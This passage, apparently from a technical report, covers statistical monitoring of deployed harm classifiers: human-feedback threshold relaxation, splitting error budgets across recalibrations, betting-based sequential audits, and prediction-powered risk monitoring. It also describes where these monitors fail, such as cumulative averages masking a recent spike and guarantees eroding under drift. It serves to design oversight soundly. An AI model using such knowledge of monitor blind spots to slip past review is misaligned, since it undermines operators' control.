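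In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) present a system that starts with a cautious threshold and relaxes it automatically. The system sends unfamiliar inputs to human reviewers and lets familiar ones pass. They count an unfamiliar input that passes as a false positive, though for a harm classifier it would be closer to a miss. Reviewers read everything at first. The system relaxes the threshold once an upper bound on the error rate, valid simultaneously for all thresholds and times, shows that the error rate will stay within the allowed rate. Reviewers also read a random share p of the inputs that pass, and each error they find there counts 1/p times in the error estimate. The guarantee holds only if the traffic does not change. For changing traffic, the method uses only recent labels, which shortens the time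 the error rate spends above the allowed rate but does not prevent it from going above.

Recent labels can mislead if they come mostly from difficult cases. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) warns that the newest labels over-represent items the system had already sent to reviewers. It also compares several responses to drift, and even with the best one, 37% of the periods after a damaging change fell below the promised level. The paper concludes that a person should then decide what to do with the model.

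### Checking often without using up the error allowance

If an operator resets its threshold every week with a failure probability of 5%, and the calibration sets are independent, the chance that at least one of the year's 52 thresholds exceeds the budget can reach 93%. Some operators may accept being over budget for two or three weeks a year. An operator that wants a 5% limit for the whole year has to divide that 5% among the resets.

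Dividing it equally gives each reset about 0.1%. At a budget of 0.05%, this raises the smallest usable calibration set from 5,990 harmless examples to about 13,900. If the operator doesn't know how many resets it will need, Dubey and Huo suggest giving the r-th one a share of

6δ / (π² r²)

These shares never add up to more than δ, however many resets there are. With δ = 5%, the first gets 3% and the 52nd gets about 0.001%, which requires about 22,800 examples. The operator has to choose the classifier before drawing the new calibration examples, and must count discarded attempts. Otherwise it could keep drawing samples until one happened to give a convenient threshold.

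Repeated audits cause a similar problem. If reviewers check an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every few labels and stop as soon as the result looks bad, the chance of a false alarm is well above 5%. A betting test, like the one that Almeida and colleagues apply to weighted data, allows them to check after every label. Suppose biology questions have raised the number of flags to 2,500 a day. The budget allows about 500 false ones, or 20% of flags. Reviewers read flags in random order, and after each one the gambler's capital changes by a factor of

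1 + λ × (M − 0.2)

where M is 1 if the flag is false and 0 if it is correct. With a stake λ of 1, a false flag multiplies the capital by 1.8 and a correct one by 0.8. If 20% of flags are false, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If 68% are false, as in this example, it reaches 20 after about ten flags. The limit of 20% can change from day to day, as long as the operator sets it before reading the next flag.

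The absence of an alarm does not prove that the classifier is within budget. To show that, the operator has to run the reverse test, which starts from the assumption that the classifier is over budget. This usually takes more labels than detecting a violation because the actual rate of false flags is closer to the allowed rate. If the budget allows half of the flags to be false and 40% actually are, reviewers need to read about 150 flags on average to show that the classifier is within budget.

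Dubey and Huo keep one such bet running through every update instead of starting a new one. The chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life is then at most the sum of two allowances, one for the bet and one for all the calibrations. In tests with recorded model scores and a total allowance of 5%, the monitor raised an alarm for all 210 harmful changes within 5,000 questions and for none of the 222 streams with a harmless change or no change. The monitor used the correct answer to every question, whereas a moderation team would have correct answers only for the flags it reviewed.

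In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use prediction-powered inference to combine a few human labels with many machine labels. In an image test with one human label and 15 machine labels per step, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The monitor using both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 760, and one using only human labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without human labels never raised an alarm.

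Their monitor tests the average error since the start, so a long period of low error can hide a recent increase. If the example's false-positive rate were 0.03% for 100 days and then jumped to 0.17%, the average would stay below 0.05% for another 16 days. An operator with a daily budget would do better to test each day's flags against that day's limit.

Sequential tests can also lose their guarantee when the reference is slightly wrong. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) gives a limit for bets based on p-values. If each p-value's distribution is off by at most ε, and one observation can multiply the capital by at most M, the chance of a false alarm within T steps is at most

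δ × (1 + Mε)^T

With M = 14, as in Leong's bets, an error of only 0.01% per step raises a 5% limit to about 20% after 1,000 steps. At the example's traffic, a monitor that scores every exchange completes 1,000 steps in less than 90 seconds.
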